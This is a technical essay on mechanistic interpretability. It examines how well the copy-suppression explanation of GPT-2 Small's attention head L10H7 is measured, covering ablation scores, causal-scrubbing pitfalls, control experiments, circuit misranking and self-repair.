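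A single connection in this small model typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small. The researchers therefore needed a lot of text to tell whether a connection helps on average, and they used a billion tokens for their random samples. In those samples, the connections with the largest KL effects all lowered the loss, but those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful, so a moderate KL effect was not good evidence that a connection lowered the loss.

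KL divergence also depends on how confident the intact model is. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) encountered this in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, when testing whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning. In cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint 89.4 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's 54.3 per cent, so the researchers expected Qwen's answers to depend more on its reasoning. But when they blocked each model's access to its reasoning while it answered, the KL divergence was smaller for Qwen. In a model trained to repair code, a related KL measure of how much the answer depends directly on the prompt varied strongly and irregularly with the model's certainty.

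L10H7's score is less affected by this problem because it compares two ablations of one model on the same text. The model's confidence still affects how much each position counts, though. Where GPT-2 Small is nearly certain of the next token, even a sizeable change in logits produces little KL divergence, so getting that change wrong lowers an explanation's score only slightly.

### False explanations that recover all the loss

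For L10H7, cancellation raises the score of an explanation that is at least partly right, but in other cases it can give a perfect score to a false one. Scheurer and colleagues showed this in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) using synthetic graphs, which are small programs whose workings are known exactly. They altered the correct explanation of each program and checked whether causal scrubbing gave the altered version a worse loss.

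In one test, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tried 24 explanations, one for each possible order. The correct explanation had a loss of zero, while shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2. Swapping the first two digits didn't change the loss, because their sum is the same either way. For the other explanations, the loss rose with the number of steps they got wrong.

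Two further tests gave false positives. In the first, the task was to calculate the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The program always returned the first bit, so it was right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11, for an average error of 0.5. The false explanation was that the program returned the second bit. Causal scrubbing then replaced the first bit at random, which made the output right half the time on every input. The average error rose by 0.5 on the two inputs the program had got right and fell by 0.5 on the two it had got wrong, so the overall error was unchanged.

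Scheurer and colleagues count this as recovering 100 per cent of the loss. But random labels also give an error of 0.5, so there is no gap to recover, and the formula divides zero by zero. They acknowledge that this program does no better than chance and add a second example that avoids the problem.

The task there was to add up a list of numbers, the last of which was always 1 or −1. The program calculated the sum correctly and then added 2, so its error was always 2. The false explanation was that the last number did not matter. Causal scrubbing left the last number unchanged half the time, which gave an error of 2. A quarter of the time it replaced 1 with −1, which offset the program's mistake and gave an error of 0. In the remaining quarter it replaced −1 with 1, which gave an error of 4. The average error was still 2, compared with 6 for random labels, so the false explanation recovered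 100 per cent of the loss.

The mistake shows up when each input is checked separately. Averaged over the swaps, the error falls from 2 to 1 on lists that end in 1 and rises from 2 to 3 on lists that end in −1. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise looking at the loss recovered on individual examples instead of relying on the average. Redwood's researchers told them they had also begun to do this.

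This kind of cancellation can only happen if the model makes errors. If a model has zero loss on every example, a swap can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged. Language models have room to improve on many tokens. GPT-2 Small's average loss is about 3, so an ablation can easily lower the loss at some positions and raise it at others.

In the discussion of the study, one reader proposed averaging the absolute difference between the original and scrubbed loss, which gives 45 per cent for L10H7. The reader noted that two errors could still cancel within a single example. A comment on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) describes such cancellation when researchers ablate many parts of a model at once and some of the damage offsets the rest. No measure based only on the output can detect this, because the output is still correct.

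Another reader proposed comparing the outputs of the original and scrubbed models by KL divergence. Scheurer and colleagues thought this would help but replied that cancellation could still occur, because it comes mainly from averaging. But KL divergences can't cancel in an average, because they are never negative. The average is zero only if the divergence is zero on every input, so any explanation that changes the predictions on some input will score below 100 per cent, though averaging can still hide where the explanation fails.

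### Why Redwood preferred expected loss

Redwood's researchers considered comparing full outputs but decided against it. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* argues that if noise partly drives a model's behaviour, an explanation would have to account for that noise to match the full distribution of the model's outputs. For example, a randomly initialised model does nothing interesting but still produces specific outputs, and reproducing them would require accounting for every random weight.

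The same appendix describes a less extreme case. A model may store two independent variables in a single neuron, so that each slightly distorts the model's reading of the other. The researchers split the model's output into the terms it needs and an interference term, then replace the interference term with values from other, randomly chosen examples. The scrubbed model makes errors of about the same size as the original model's, but on different examples, so its expected loss stays roughly the same. Absolute change in loss and KL divergence still penalize the explanation on almost every example where there was interference. The method works only if the interference is unstructured. If other parts of the model compensate for it, the explanation has to include that compensation.

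One participant in the discussion of Scheurer and colleagues' study defended expected loss on similar grounds. Someone might want to know why a model does well on a test set to predict whether it will do well on other data, they argued, and understanding random interference would not help with that. Another replied that a rule of thumb that barely affects the loss on one set of texts could be crucial on another, and that a leftover memorised pattern that does no net harm on the first set could ruin performance on the second. An explanation scored only by expected loss could omit both and still appear complete.

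For L10H7, which score is more informative depends on what the unexplained changes are. If they are mostly interference, 82 per cent is a fair measure of how well the explanation accounts for the head lowering the loss, and the absolute score is low because the explanation doesn't reproduce noise. If they follow a pattern, such as the same side effect whenever the head attends to a particular kind of word, the explanation is missing something real that the net score doesn't show. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases. Nor can the fact that the head hurts predictions almost as often as it helps, because a simple and consistent rule can also be wrong nearly half the time.

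### Three assessments of the same comparisons

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) provides terms for describing such disagreements. It studies explanations of single predictions, such as a list of the factors that led a lender's model to reject an applicant. It breaks each test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model into three parts: the comparisons the test makes, how it assesses the model's response to each comparison, and how it combines the assessments into one number. The paper's formal framework covers tests that change the input to a fixed model. CSPA changes the model itself, so the paper's terms apply to it only by analogy.

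In these terms, the three scores for L10H7 differ only in assessment. They all compare the intact model with the two ablated versions at each position of the same text, average each kind of damage, and then divide. Two of the eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyse differ in a similar way. One keeps only the words an explanation selects and takes the signed drop in the model's score for its original answer, so an explanation gets credit if the score rises. The other disturbs the features the explanation does not select and takes the absolute change, so movement in either direction counts against the explanation.

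Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The net and absolute loss scores meet this definition because, in the two-position example, the first explanation scores higher than the other by net loss (80 per cent to 50) but lower by absolute loss (55 per cent to 63). A researcher refining an explanation of L10H7 could therefore end up with a different mechanism depending on which score they followed.

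How to aggregate is also a choice. Shlegeris proposed searching for the most damaging set of permitted swaps, which amounts to taking a maximum instead of an average. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would catch their false explanations, but they expected a maximum to vary less smoothly and to give less information about how wrong an explanation is.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that disagreements like this arise because each criterion defines a different quantity, not because of errors in measuring one true value. The choice of criterion depends on what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. McDougall and colleagues' central claim, that copy suppression makes up at least 76.9 per cent of L10H7's role, does not specify which quantity "role" refers to. If the head's role is the benefit it brings to the model, the figure is 82 per cent. If its role is everything it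 does to the predictions, the KL score of 76.9 per cent is the natural choice. If its role is its effect on the correct token at each position, the figure is 45 per cent and the claim of "at least 76.9" is false.

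## What a high score shows about the explanation

A score of 76.9 per cent would be weak evidence for copy suppression if CSPA preserved most of what any head does. In an appendix, McDougall and colleagues reasoned that if the score measures copy suppression, it should be lower for heads that do something else. They tested this by running CSPA on all 36 heads in layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2 Small, because nearly all the heads in earlier layers have small direct effects.

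L10H7 had the highest score, but the QK and OV ablations also recovered more than 50 per cent of the KL divergence for many other heads. The researchers name only one other copy-suppression head in these layers, L11H10, which suppresses copying less, according to their companion post. So most of the heads that scored above 50 per cent probably have some other main function.

### Where the scale starts

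On the published scale, 0 per cent is the model with the head's direct effect averaged away. That is a sensible zero for asking how much of L10H7's effect survives the ablation. It is too low for asking whether L10H7 is specifically a copy-suppression head, because a head with a different function can score over 50. For that question, a better zero is the score C that the same ablation gives to heads the explanation is not about:

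adjusted score = (score − C) / (1 − C)

L10H7's 76.9 would become 54 if C were 50 per cent, and 42 if C were 60 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, because the appendix gives just "more than 50 per cent" for "many" heads. They also assume that none of the high-scoring heads do any copy suppression, which makes the correction too large if some of them do a little.

Unrelated heads might score so high for at least two reasons. One is that KL divergence grows with the square of the change in logits, so an ablation needs to reproduce only about 29 per cent of a head's influence on the logits to score 50.

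The other reason is that the QK filter keeps the source tokens that the model already predicts as likely next tokens. Heads that copy tokens forward also tend to attend to likely next tokens, so the filter keeps the sources that matter for them too. The filter distinguishes heads that deal with repeated, predictable tokens from heads that don't, but only the OV part of the ablation distinguishes promoting a token from suppressing it.

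McDougall and colleagues ran two versions of the control. One discards any projection that would raise the source token's logit, as CSPA does. The other keeps projections in both directions, so it would preserve much of the effect of a head that attends to a name and raises its logit. A high score in the second version shows that a head changes the logits of the tokens it attends to, which both copying and copy-suppression heads do.

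### The score depends on how much the test deletes

An ablation that deletes nothing leaves the predictions unchanged and scores 100 per cent. Making any explanation vaguer can therefore raise its score, which is why Redwood's researchers preferred their explanation of induction heads that scored 86 per cent to a vaguer one that scored 91.

L10H7 is a clearer example because McDougall and colleagues tested one claim about it at three levels of strictness. The claim is that the head attends to a token because the model is predicting it. CSPA's QK filter leaves the attention unchanged, but in a separate appendix they recalculated it. For each source token, they kept only the component of the query's input along that token's unembedding vector, so at the destination the head could respond only to how strongly the model predicts that token. None of the three tests restricted the head's output.

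| Test of the QK claim | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Original attention, with contributions from only the 5 per cent most strongly predicted source tokens | 95.2 per cent |
| Attention recalculated from the predictions of the source token and closely related tokens, with a fitted scale and offset for every vocabulary item | 61 per cent |
| Attention recalculated from the prediction of the source token alone | 25 per cent |

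The 95.2 and the 25 are both scores for the explanation that the head attends to what the model predicts. A reader who saw only the 95.2 would think the QK circuit was almost fully explained.

The middle row shows that fitting parameters can also raise the score. It uses about 100,000 fitted numbers, a scale and an offset for each of the 50,257 vocabulary items. The researchers fitted them on different text from the text used for scoring, so the gain from 25 to 61 isn't overfitting in the usual sense. But the fitted numbers describe how readily L10H7 attends to each word and don't explain why, and a good share of the gain may come from them. CSPA itself has no fitted parameters. It takes its directions from the unembedding matrix, and its only threshold is the 5 per cent.

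McDougall and colleagues recognised that the control on other heads had exposed a weakness. In the published version they say they were looking into projections on the QK circuit, which they expected to recover less for other heads. That would be a real improvement even though it also lowers L10H7's score. If the simple projection explained 25 per cent of L10H7 and 2 per cent of a typical neighbour, it would identify the head's function better than a filter that explains 95 per cent of one and 60 per cent of the other. (Apart from L10H7's 25 and 95, these numbers are invented.)

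### Reporting the amount deleted

One remedy is to publish the score together with how much the ablation deletes. At the thousandth position of a text, L10H7 adds up a thousand result vectors, one for each source token. Each vector has 768 numbers but is determined by only 64, because GPT-2 Small divides its 768 dimensions among twelve heads. The head's output at this position therefore depends on 64,000 numbers. CSPA keeps one number for each of fifty source tokens and replaces the rest with averages or drops it, so it retains about one number in 1,280.

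However, this count leaves out the attention probabilities that CSPA copies from the normal run, and including them would make the ablation look far less severe. The simple query projection deletes no output numbers, so by this count it is the mildest possible test, yet it lowers the score by 75 points. Counting deleted dimensions is therefore most useful for comparing versions of one ablation. For example, researchers could vary CSPA's threshold and plot the score with 1, 5 and 20 per cent of source tokens kept. If the score were still above 90 at 1 per cent, the claim about which tokens matter would be much more specific.

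*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models answer questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", mainly in Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google. It estimates how much each neuron in the later MLP blocks contributes to changing the answer when a question is negated. The top 1 per cent of neurons, 3,533 of them, accounted for 39.7 per cent of the positive contributions. Together, the two percentages show that the effect is concentrated, but that most of it lies outside the top 1 per cent.

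### Random deletions of the same size

The other remedy is to compare the explanation with a random one that deletes equally much. Rough calculations suggest that CSPA would do very well. Keeping a random 5 per cent of source tokens, instead of the most strongly predicted ones, would score roughly 5 per cent if the head's effect at each position came from a single source token, and nearer 10 per cent if it came from many tokens with effects in the same direction. The real filter scores 95.2 per cent. For the OV part, projecting each result vector onto a random one of the 64 available directions would preserve about a sixty-fourth of the squared effect, or 1.6 per cent, if all directions affected the predictions equally, compared with 81.1 per cent for the real projection.

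By this standard, almost none of L10H7's score is due to chance, but the comparison with other heads suggested that perhaps half of it is not specific to L10H7. Both can be true because the two controls test different things. Replacing the explanation with a random deletion in the same head tests whether unembedding vectors and predicted tokens matter at all for L10H7. Running CSPA on other heads tests whether the explanation describes something distinctive about L10H7 or something that late heads have in common.

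Random directions are also a weak control, because any direction that raises or lowers the logits of likely words will do better than a random one, whatever the head's function. A harder control for the filter would keep the same number of source tokens, but choose those the model predicts most strongly at some other position in the same text. These would be similar kinds of words, but they would no longer match the model's predictions at the destination. A control for the projection could use the unembedding vector of a different source token with about the same predicted probability. If CSPA still outperformed these controls by a wide margin, the result would support the claim that the head attends to and suppresses the specific tokens the model is predicting.

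Yoon and colleagues used random controls this way for heads. They ranked the heads by how much their attention from the last token of the question changes when the question contains a negation. Then, while the model answered the negated question, they replaced the selected heads' outputs with those from the plain question. On prompts not used for the ranking, this moved the model's preference back towards the original answer more than restoring matched random components did. Subtracting the random components' effect matters because restoring any group of components to its state on the plain question removes some information about the negation, and the selected heads' raw effect would include that general part.

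The comparison supports the choice of heads, but it does not test the functions assigned to them, such as retrieving the original answer. Evidence for those functions comes from other methods, including the logit lens and separate interventions on the attention to particular tokens.

### Matched heads in GPT-2 Small

A control is reliable only if the ablation it relies on is implemented correctly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program meant to ablate single heads in GPT-2 Small and found that it did not. In each layer, the model places the outputs of twelve heads side by side, 64 numbers each, and multiplies the combined row by the output matrix. To remove one head, a program has to set that head's 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication. The faulty program instead zeroed 64 numbers of the result, each of which already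 contained contributions from all twelve heads. It therefore deleted an arbitrary slice of the layer's output and reported the resulting damage as the effect of one head.

Huang compared the two procedures on a copying task. The model reads four random words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and must predict the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much ablating it raised the loss on the fourth word. The results of the correct and faulty procedures had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family, the correlation was 0.001.

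Such a mistake would be hard to notice from the fraction explained, because the score would still be a plausible percentage even though its denominator was the damage from deleting a mixture of heads. Only checking the program itself, or comparing it with a correct version, would reveal the mistake. Huang's code includes tests that the right 64 numbers become zero and that all the others stay unchanged.

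The same study shows that an ablation can cause damage that appears in the loss but not in the accuracy. GPT-2 Small got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right. An ablation can make the model much less confident on these examples without changing its top answer, so accuracy may stay the same. On an arithmetic task used for comparison, the model got 0 per cent right, so its accuracy could not fall. The loss could still rise or fall on both tasks.

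Huang then selected the five heads with the largest effect on 100 examples and measured them on another 100. Ablating one of them raised the loss by 0.412 on average. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029, and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set, which averaged 0.051. No set of either kind had an average effect as large as that of the selected heads. The layer-matched sets are the fairer comparison because a head's layer can affect how much ablating it raises the loss, regardless of the head's function.

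This is weaker evidence than it looks that the five heads perform the copying. Three of them are in layer 0, and on the textbook account an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so these three cannot be induction heads. Ablating the five heads must also have raised the arithmetic loss by about 0.27, because their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by only 0.139. Nearly 8 per cent of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least that large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27 per cent of random sets matched or exceeded it. The five heads matter a great deal to GPT-2 Small, but probably for many tasks.

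Huang replaced heads only with zeros, which may account for some of the damage, and did not try to explain what the heads compute. Still, two of the study's safeguards would be easy to add to a score like L10H7's. Researchers could report the score beside those of the other eleven heads in layer 10. They could also fix the ablation's rules on one set of texts and score the ablation on another, which would answer the concern that McDougall and colleagues widened their definition of copy suppression as they refined CSPA.

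### When the score prefers the worse explanation

The controls so far compare an explanation with random alternatives or apply it to other heads. Researchers more often must choose between two serious candidates, and they usually take the one with the higher score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for circuits.

They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so neither had the advantage of deleting less of the model. For each circuit, they resampled the activations outside it and calculated the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the intact model's. On separate prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. (On a year-completion task, they counted valid answers instead.) They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on this count.

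The candidates came from four automatic search methods, applied to four tasks in pretrained language models. KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method. Scores based on differences in logits or probabilities did little better, misranking 16.4 and 17.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 18.0 per cent for KL divergence over the same pool. KL divergence also misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of pairs on these tasks when Geng and colleagues made candidates without the search methods, by swapping random components in and out of published circuits.

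Most of the mistakes were small. In the misranked pairs from the search methods, the preferred circuit was on average 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less accurate, depending on the method. Each test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so where a prompt has one answer, a difference of one point is three answers out of 300. Some of these pairs may be practically tied. Among the randomly edited circuits, though, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs differed by at least five points.

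It is also debatable whether the circuit with more matching answers is the better one. Counting answers considers only the model's top choice, and a circuit can get that right while badly distorting the other probabilities. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree, since a small change in probability can flip a close decision while a larger change elsewhere does not affect the answer. If the goal is to reproduce the full distribution, some of the misrankings would be correct choices.

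The disagreement grew with other replacement values. On the year-completion task, the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits rose from 4.4 per cent with resampling to 53.4 per cent with zeros, which is no better than chance. Geng and colleagues always counted matching answers under resampling, so part of that 53.4 per cent must come from the difference between the two kinds of ablation. Miller and colleagues had already shown that changing the kind of ablation can move a circuit's score in either direction.

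Geng and colleagues think the replacements cause many of the errors. The components inside a circuit still compute normally, but some of their inputs are replaced with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. A circuit can score well because it tolerates these inputs, even if it is a poorer account of what the model does with normal ones. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs they found a restoration that reversed the pair's ranking by KL divergence, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs it was enough to restore about 5 per cent of the groups of connections, typically the excluded inputs to a single component.

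The same restoration worked on new prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 96. But the search could try up to fifty restorations per pair, and it only had to reverse a choice between two circuits. Judging the result fully would require knowing how often the same search could turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

### What carries over to a single head

CSPA largely avoids the distortion that Geng and colleagues describe. The rest of the model runs intact, so L10H7 receives its normal inputs, and the researchers change only the head's direct contribution to the logits. No later layer processes an artificial value, and only the final normalisation could be affected by one.

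Causal scrubbing makes it harder to tell whether a low score reflects a bad explanation or a bad environment for testing it. In Redwood's test, the induction heads received a mixture of signals from two texts, and the score rose from 76 to 91 per cent when the researchers left four first-layer heads intact. Restoring a few intact signals around a circuit has much the same effect.

The problem of choosing between candidates applies to both heads. L10H7's 76.9 per cent is the score of one explanation, with no alternative of the same size for comparison. Projecting each result vector onto a slightly different direction would delete exactly as much as CSPA does and might score higher. If two such versions scored 77 and 79 per cent, the results for circuits suggest that the two-point difference would be a poor reason to prefer the higher-scoring one.

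Different explanations can also fit equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same search for a copying circuit three times on words of similar frequency, and got circuits that did the same job with different connections. The connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest of five models. Many individual connections are therefore optional as long as enough of the others remain. The researchers also trained small transformers to use separate components for two different rules, and their method detected the difference. Weak tests are therefore a less likely reason for their finding one mechanism in the larger models.

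Different rules for choosing source tokens within a single head can also get the same score. If L10H7's effect at the thousandth position comes from one or two tokens, any rule whose fifty tokens include them will score as well as the real one. "Keep the words the model is predicting" and "keep the words that are central to the topic of the passage" might select many of the same tokens on ordinary web pages. The score can't distinguish these rules unless the text contains enough places where they select different tokens.

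Researchers can test whether a prediction attracts a head's attention by changing the prediction while keeping the text, and therefore its topic, the same. McDougall and colleagues did this on the name-completion task. They took the part of an earlier head's output that points along the correct name's unembedding vector and added different amounts of it to the input of L10H7's query. The more they added, the more L10H7 attended to that name. This is direct evidence, on one narrow task, that a prediction can attract the head's attention. A score obtained with the original attention pattern could not have provided this evidence.

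## What the 77 per cent figure leaves out

CSPA deletes part of what L10H7 writes, and the 23.1 per cent missing from the score of 76.9 per cent measures the effect of that deletion. The test does not cover some of the head's behaviour, including how strongly it attends to each token and everything it changes through later layers, so an explanation could score 100 per cent without accounting for either.

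### Related words

Most of the missing 23.1 per cent comes from the OV projection, which keeps only each source token's suppression of itself. L10H7 often suppresses a related word more than the source token. McDougall and colleagues examined pairs of positions with attention above 10 per cent. The source token was the most suppressed token in about 36 per cent of these pairs and ranked second to tenth in another 42 per cent. In 90 per cent of that second group, the most suppressed token was a related form of the source token.

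Two tokens counted as related if they differed only in capitalisation, in being singular or plural, or in having a space at the start. (GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it.) Words with the same root, such as "drive" and "driver", also counted, as did a word and a fragment of it. For example, one text contains "Berkeley" with no space before it, which GPT-2 splits into "Ber" and "keley". When the model is later about to predict "Berkeley" as a single token after "university of", L10H7 attends to "keley" and suppresses "Berkeley".

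CSPA preserves some of this suppression, because related tokens have similar unembedding vectors. When a related form was the most suppressed token, its vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.520 with the source token's (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head attends to "prisons" and lowers its logit by 3 and the logit of "prison" by 4. If the two vectors have the same length and a similarity of 0.52, the projected output still lowers "prisons" by 3 but lowers "prison" by only 1.56. If the model was about to predict "prison", CSPA has removed more than half of the useful suppression.

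This similarity cannot fully explain why L10H7 suppresses related words. A head that wrote only against the source token's vector would suppress a related word about half as much as the source token, but L10H7 often suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues suggest "semantic copy suppression" as a better description, in which the head suppresses every token related to the one it attends to.

On that wider definition, part of the missing 23.1 per cent is copy suppression, but nobody has measured how much. One could measure it by projecting each result vector onto the space spanned by the unembedding vectors of the source token and its related forms. One would also need to run this projection on other heads as a control. McDougall and colleagues used such a space when testing the head's queries, but scored the head's output using only the source token.

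The QK filter may also delete some suppression of related words. It ranks each source token by how likely that exact token is to come next. After "university of", the fragment "keley" is an unlikely next token even though "Berkeley" is a likely one, so the filter may replace the contribution from "keley" with an average.

### Function words and less predicted tokens

CSPA also discards the contributions of tokens that L10H7 attends to but does not suppress, many of them function words such as "of". A random sample of other tokens that the head does not suppress included many connecting words and few nouns. McDougall and colleagues note that function words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than other tokens. A logit is a dot product with the unembedding vector, so the same output changes a function word's logit less.

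Function words are often likely next tokens, so the filter will often keep them as sources. The projection then removes most of what the head writes when it attends to them. How much this lowers the score depends on how much attention the head pays to function words in running text.

The source tokens outside the top 5 per cent matter less, since averaging their contributions lowers the figure by less than 5 points. The rest of the missing 23.1 per cent is whatever else the head writes, such as direct support for a right answer or side effects on unrelated words. The published results do not break it down further.

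### How strongly the head attends

CSPA takes L10H7's attention from the normal run, so an explanation can score well without accounting for that attention. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the prediction of each source token, they recovered only 25 per cent of the KL divergence, and the worst failures often involved proper nouns. The head attended most strongly to a capitalised word nine times as often in the intact model as under this ablation.

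Allowing for related tokens and fitting a scale and an offset for each vocabulary item raised the score to 61 per cent. Both tests left the head's output intact, so their scores should be compared with the 95.2 per cent from the QK filter alone, not the 76.9 per cent. McDougall and colleagues did not report a score for recalculated attention and projected output together.

CSPA's scores allow a rough guess at the missing figure, which is the score for an explanation that has to account for the head's attention as well as its output. If the shortfalls of CSPA's two parts added up, its joint score would be 76.3 per cent, and if the two scores multiplied, it would be 77.2. The reported score lies between them. With the improved attention test, adding the shortfalls gives 42 per cent and multiplying the scores gives 49. With the simple version, the results are 6 and 20 per cent. If either rule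 holds, the missing figure would be below 50 per cent by KL divergence.

### What the keys and queries contain

The attention a token gets depends on its key as well as on the query, so McDougall and colleagues tested the keys separately. They took the 5 per cent of positions where L10H7 helps the model most and selected the two tokens that got the most attention at each, excluding the marker at the start of the text. They then kept only the part of each key's input that lies along the token's effective embedding, which represents the token's identity but not its context. The median change in attention was −0.09, and a quarter of the tokens lost at least 0.19. These losses were large, since attention to these tokens had averaged 0.21.

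To isolate what the earlier layers compute from a token alone, the researchers ran the model with every head restricted to the current token and the start-of-text marker. When they built the keys from the residual stream of this run, the median change shrank to −0.06, so some of the missing information comes from the token itself but is absent from its effective embedding. The remaining drop suggests that L10H7 also uses information from the surrounding words when it selects a token to suppress.

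The same kind of test on the queries also reduced attention substantially in many cases. The researchers kept only the part of the query along the attended token's unembedding vector. This part represents how strongly the model predicts that token. The perpendicular part they removed also matters for the head's attention, but they do not know what it represents.

The perpendicular part may carry a second signal about the same prediction. On the name-completion task, McDougall and colleagues broke down the difference between L10H7's attention to the correct name and to the repeated one. Most of it came from two earlier heads, L9H6 and L9H9, which copy the correct name into the model's output. For both heads, the part of the output perpendicular to the name's unembedding vector contributed slightly more than the part along it. Adding more of either part of L9H9's output to L10H7's query increased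 the attention to the correct name.

So, at least on this task, the heads that make the prediction also supply the unexplained signal. This supports the claim that L10H7 responds to copying by earlier heads, and counts against the simpler claim that it responds only to how far the residual stream points towards a token's unembedding vector.

### Effects through later layers

The 77 per cent figure covers only L10H7's direct effect, so it omits anything the head does by changing the input of later components. This omission looks minor when measured by loss. Cutting the direct path accounts for about 86 per cent of the combined rise in loss from cutting the direct and indirect paths separately.

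KL divergence may give a very different balance between the direct and indirect paths. McDougall and colleagues' chart of these losses also gives KL divergences of 0.0030 and 0.0032 for the two ablations. If these values are correct, the indirect paths change the model's predictions about as much as the direct path does, but their helpful and harmful changes mostly cancel in the average loss. The score of 76.9 per cent would then apply to only about half of the head's influence on the predictions. However, the same two values appear on another chart, which compares two different sets of indirect paths, so one of the charts may be mislabelled.

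Part of the indirect effect runs through L11H10, the other suppressing head, which suppresses a repeated token more than usual when L10H7 has not. The direct-path ablation prevents this compensation because L11H10 still receives L10H7's normal output. The resulting rise in loss therefore measures how much L10H7's direct output lowers the loss when nothing compensates for its removal. Deleting the whole head might raise the loss by less, since L11H10 could then compensate.

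### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Damaging one component changes the behaviour of later ones, which make up for some of the loss. This complicates any score that divides by the measured effect of an ablation, because that effect can be much smaller than the component's normal contribution.

McDougall and colleagues studied self-repair on the name-completion task by ablating the three main heads that copy the correct name. They measured how much each later component contributed to the gap between the logits of the correct and repeated names, before and after the ablation. A suppressing head that contributes −2 before and −0.5 after, for example, has repaired 1.5 of the damage by suppressing less. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39 per cent of the total repair.

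The researchers propose that without the copying heads, the model no longer predicts the name strongly, so the suppressing heads have little to attend to. To test this, they replaced the signal that the suppressing heads receive from the copying heads with a signal from sentences where no name repeats. L10H7's attention to the correct name then exceeded its attention to the repeated name by only 0.08 on average, and L11H10's by 0.0006.

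Other heads compensate in the opposite way. These backup heads promote the name they attend to, and they normally attend to it less when another head has already copied it. The researchers used the weights to calculate how strongly each later head would attend to each of 141 names after L9H6 or L9H9 had copied one of them. For L10H7 and L11H10, the copied name's median rank was first. For two of the backup heads, L10H10 and L11H2, it ranked between 136th and last.

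The 39 per cent is a share of the model's repair on one narrow task when three other heads are missing, so it cannot make up any of the shortfall in L10H7's score on ordinary text.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text, mostly in Pythia and GPT-2 models. They ablated one head at a time by resampling, then compared the change in the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the actual change in that logit. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3.

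Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with a clear direct effect, the size of that effect at a given token had no visible relationship to the damage from removing the head there. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant if the model fully compensates for its removal, or still important.

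Some of the repair involves no other head or MLP block. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual vector by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter in the cases they studied, so the new factor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution counts for more. If the head is in the last layer and nothing else reads its output, the change in a token's logit is

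Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take invented values of 15 for the original logit, −0.5 for ΔDE and 1.02 for S/S′. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2 per cent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate of 30 per cent for the contribution of normalisation, though they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from small sets of neurons in later MLP blocks. Like L10H7, these neurons normally oppose what an earlier head has written, and they oppose it less when that head is removed. The neurons that did the most repair differed from prompt to prompt.

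McDougall and colleagues used the direct effect in the denominator, which avoids compensation by later heads and neurons but not necessarily the effect of normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, but removing L10H7 could make it longer, because this head usually writes against a prediction already in the stream. Holding the final scale fixed in both CSPA and the mean ablation would show whether this changes the score.

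### Whether L10H7 has a second job

The low scores for recalculated attention could mean that L10H7 has another function, or that it suppresses copying in ways the test did not detect. McDougall and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. After improving the attention test, they looked at the 57 positions out of 6,000 where its predictions still differed from the intact model's by a KL divergence of at least 0.1. In 39 of them, the head's strongest attention was on a capitalised word, far more often than such words occur in ordinary text. The researchers concluded that the test was missing cases of copy suppression, probably of names.

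The same appendix also states that the 61 per cent result "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions". These two readings are hard to reconcile, and the count of capitalised words does not show which is right. A head that suppresses repeated names would often attend to capitalised words, but so would a head that tracked which people or places a passage is about. It would help to know how often, in the 39 cases, the model was about to predict the capitalised word or a related form of it, and the other 18 cases also need an explanation.

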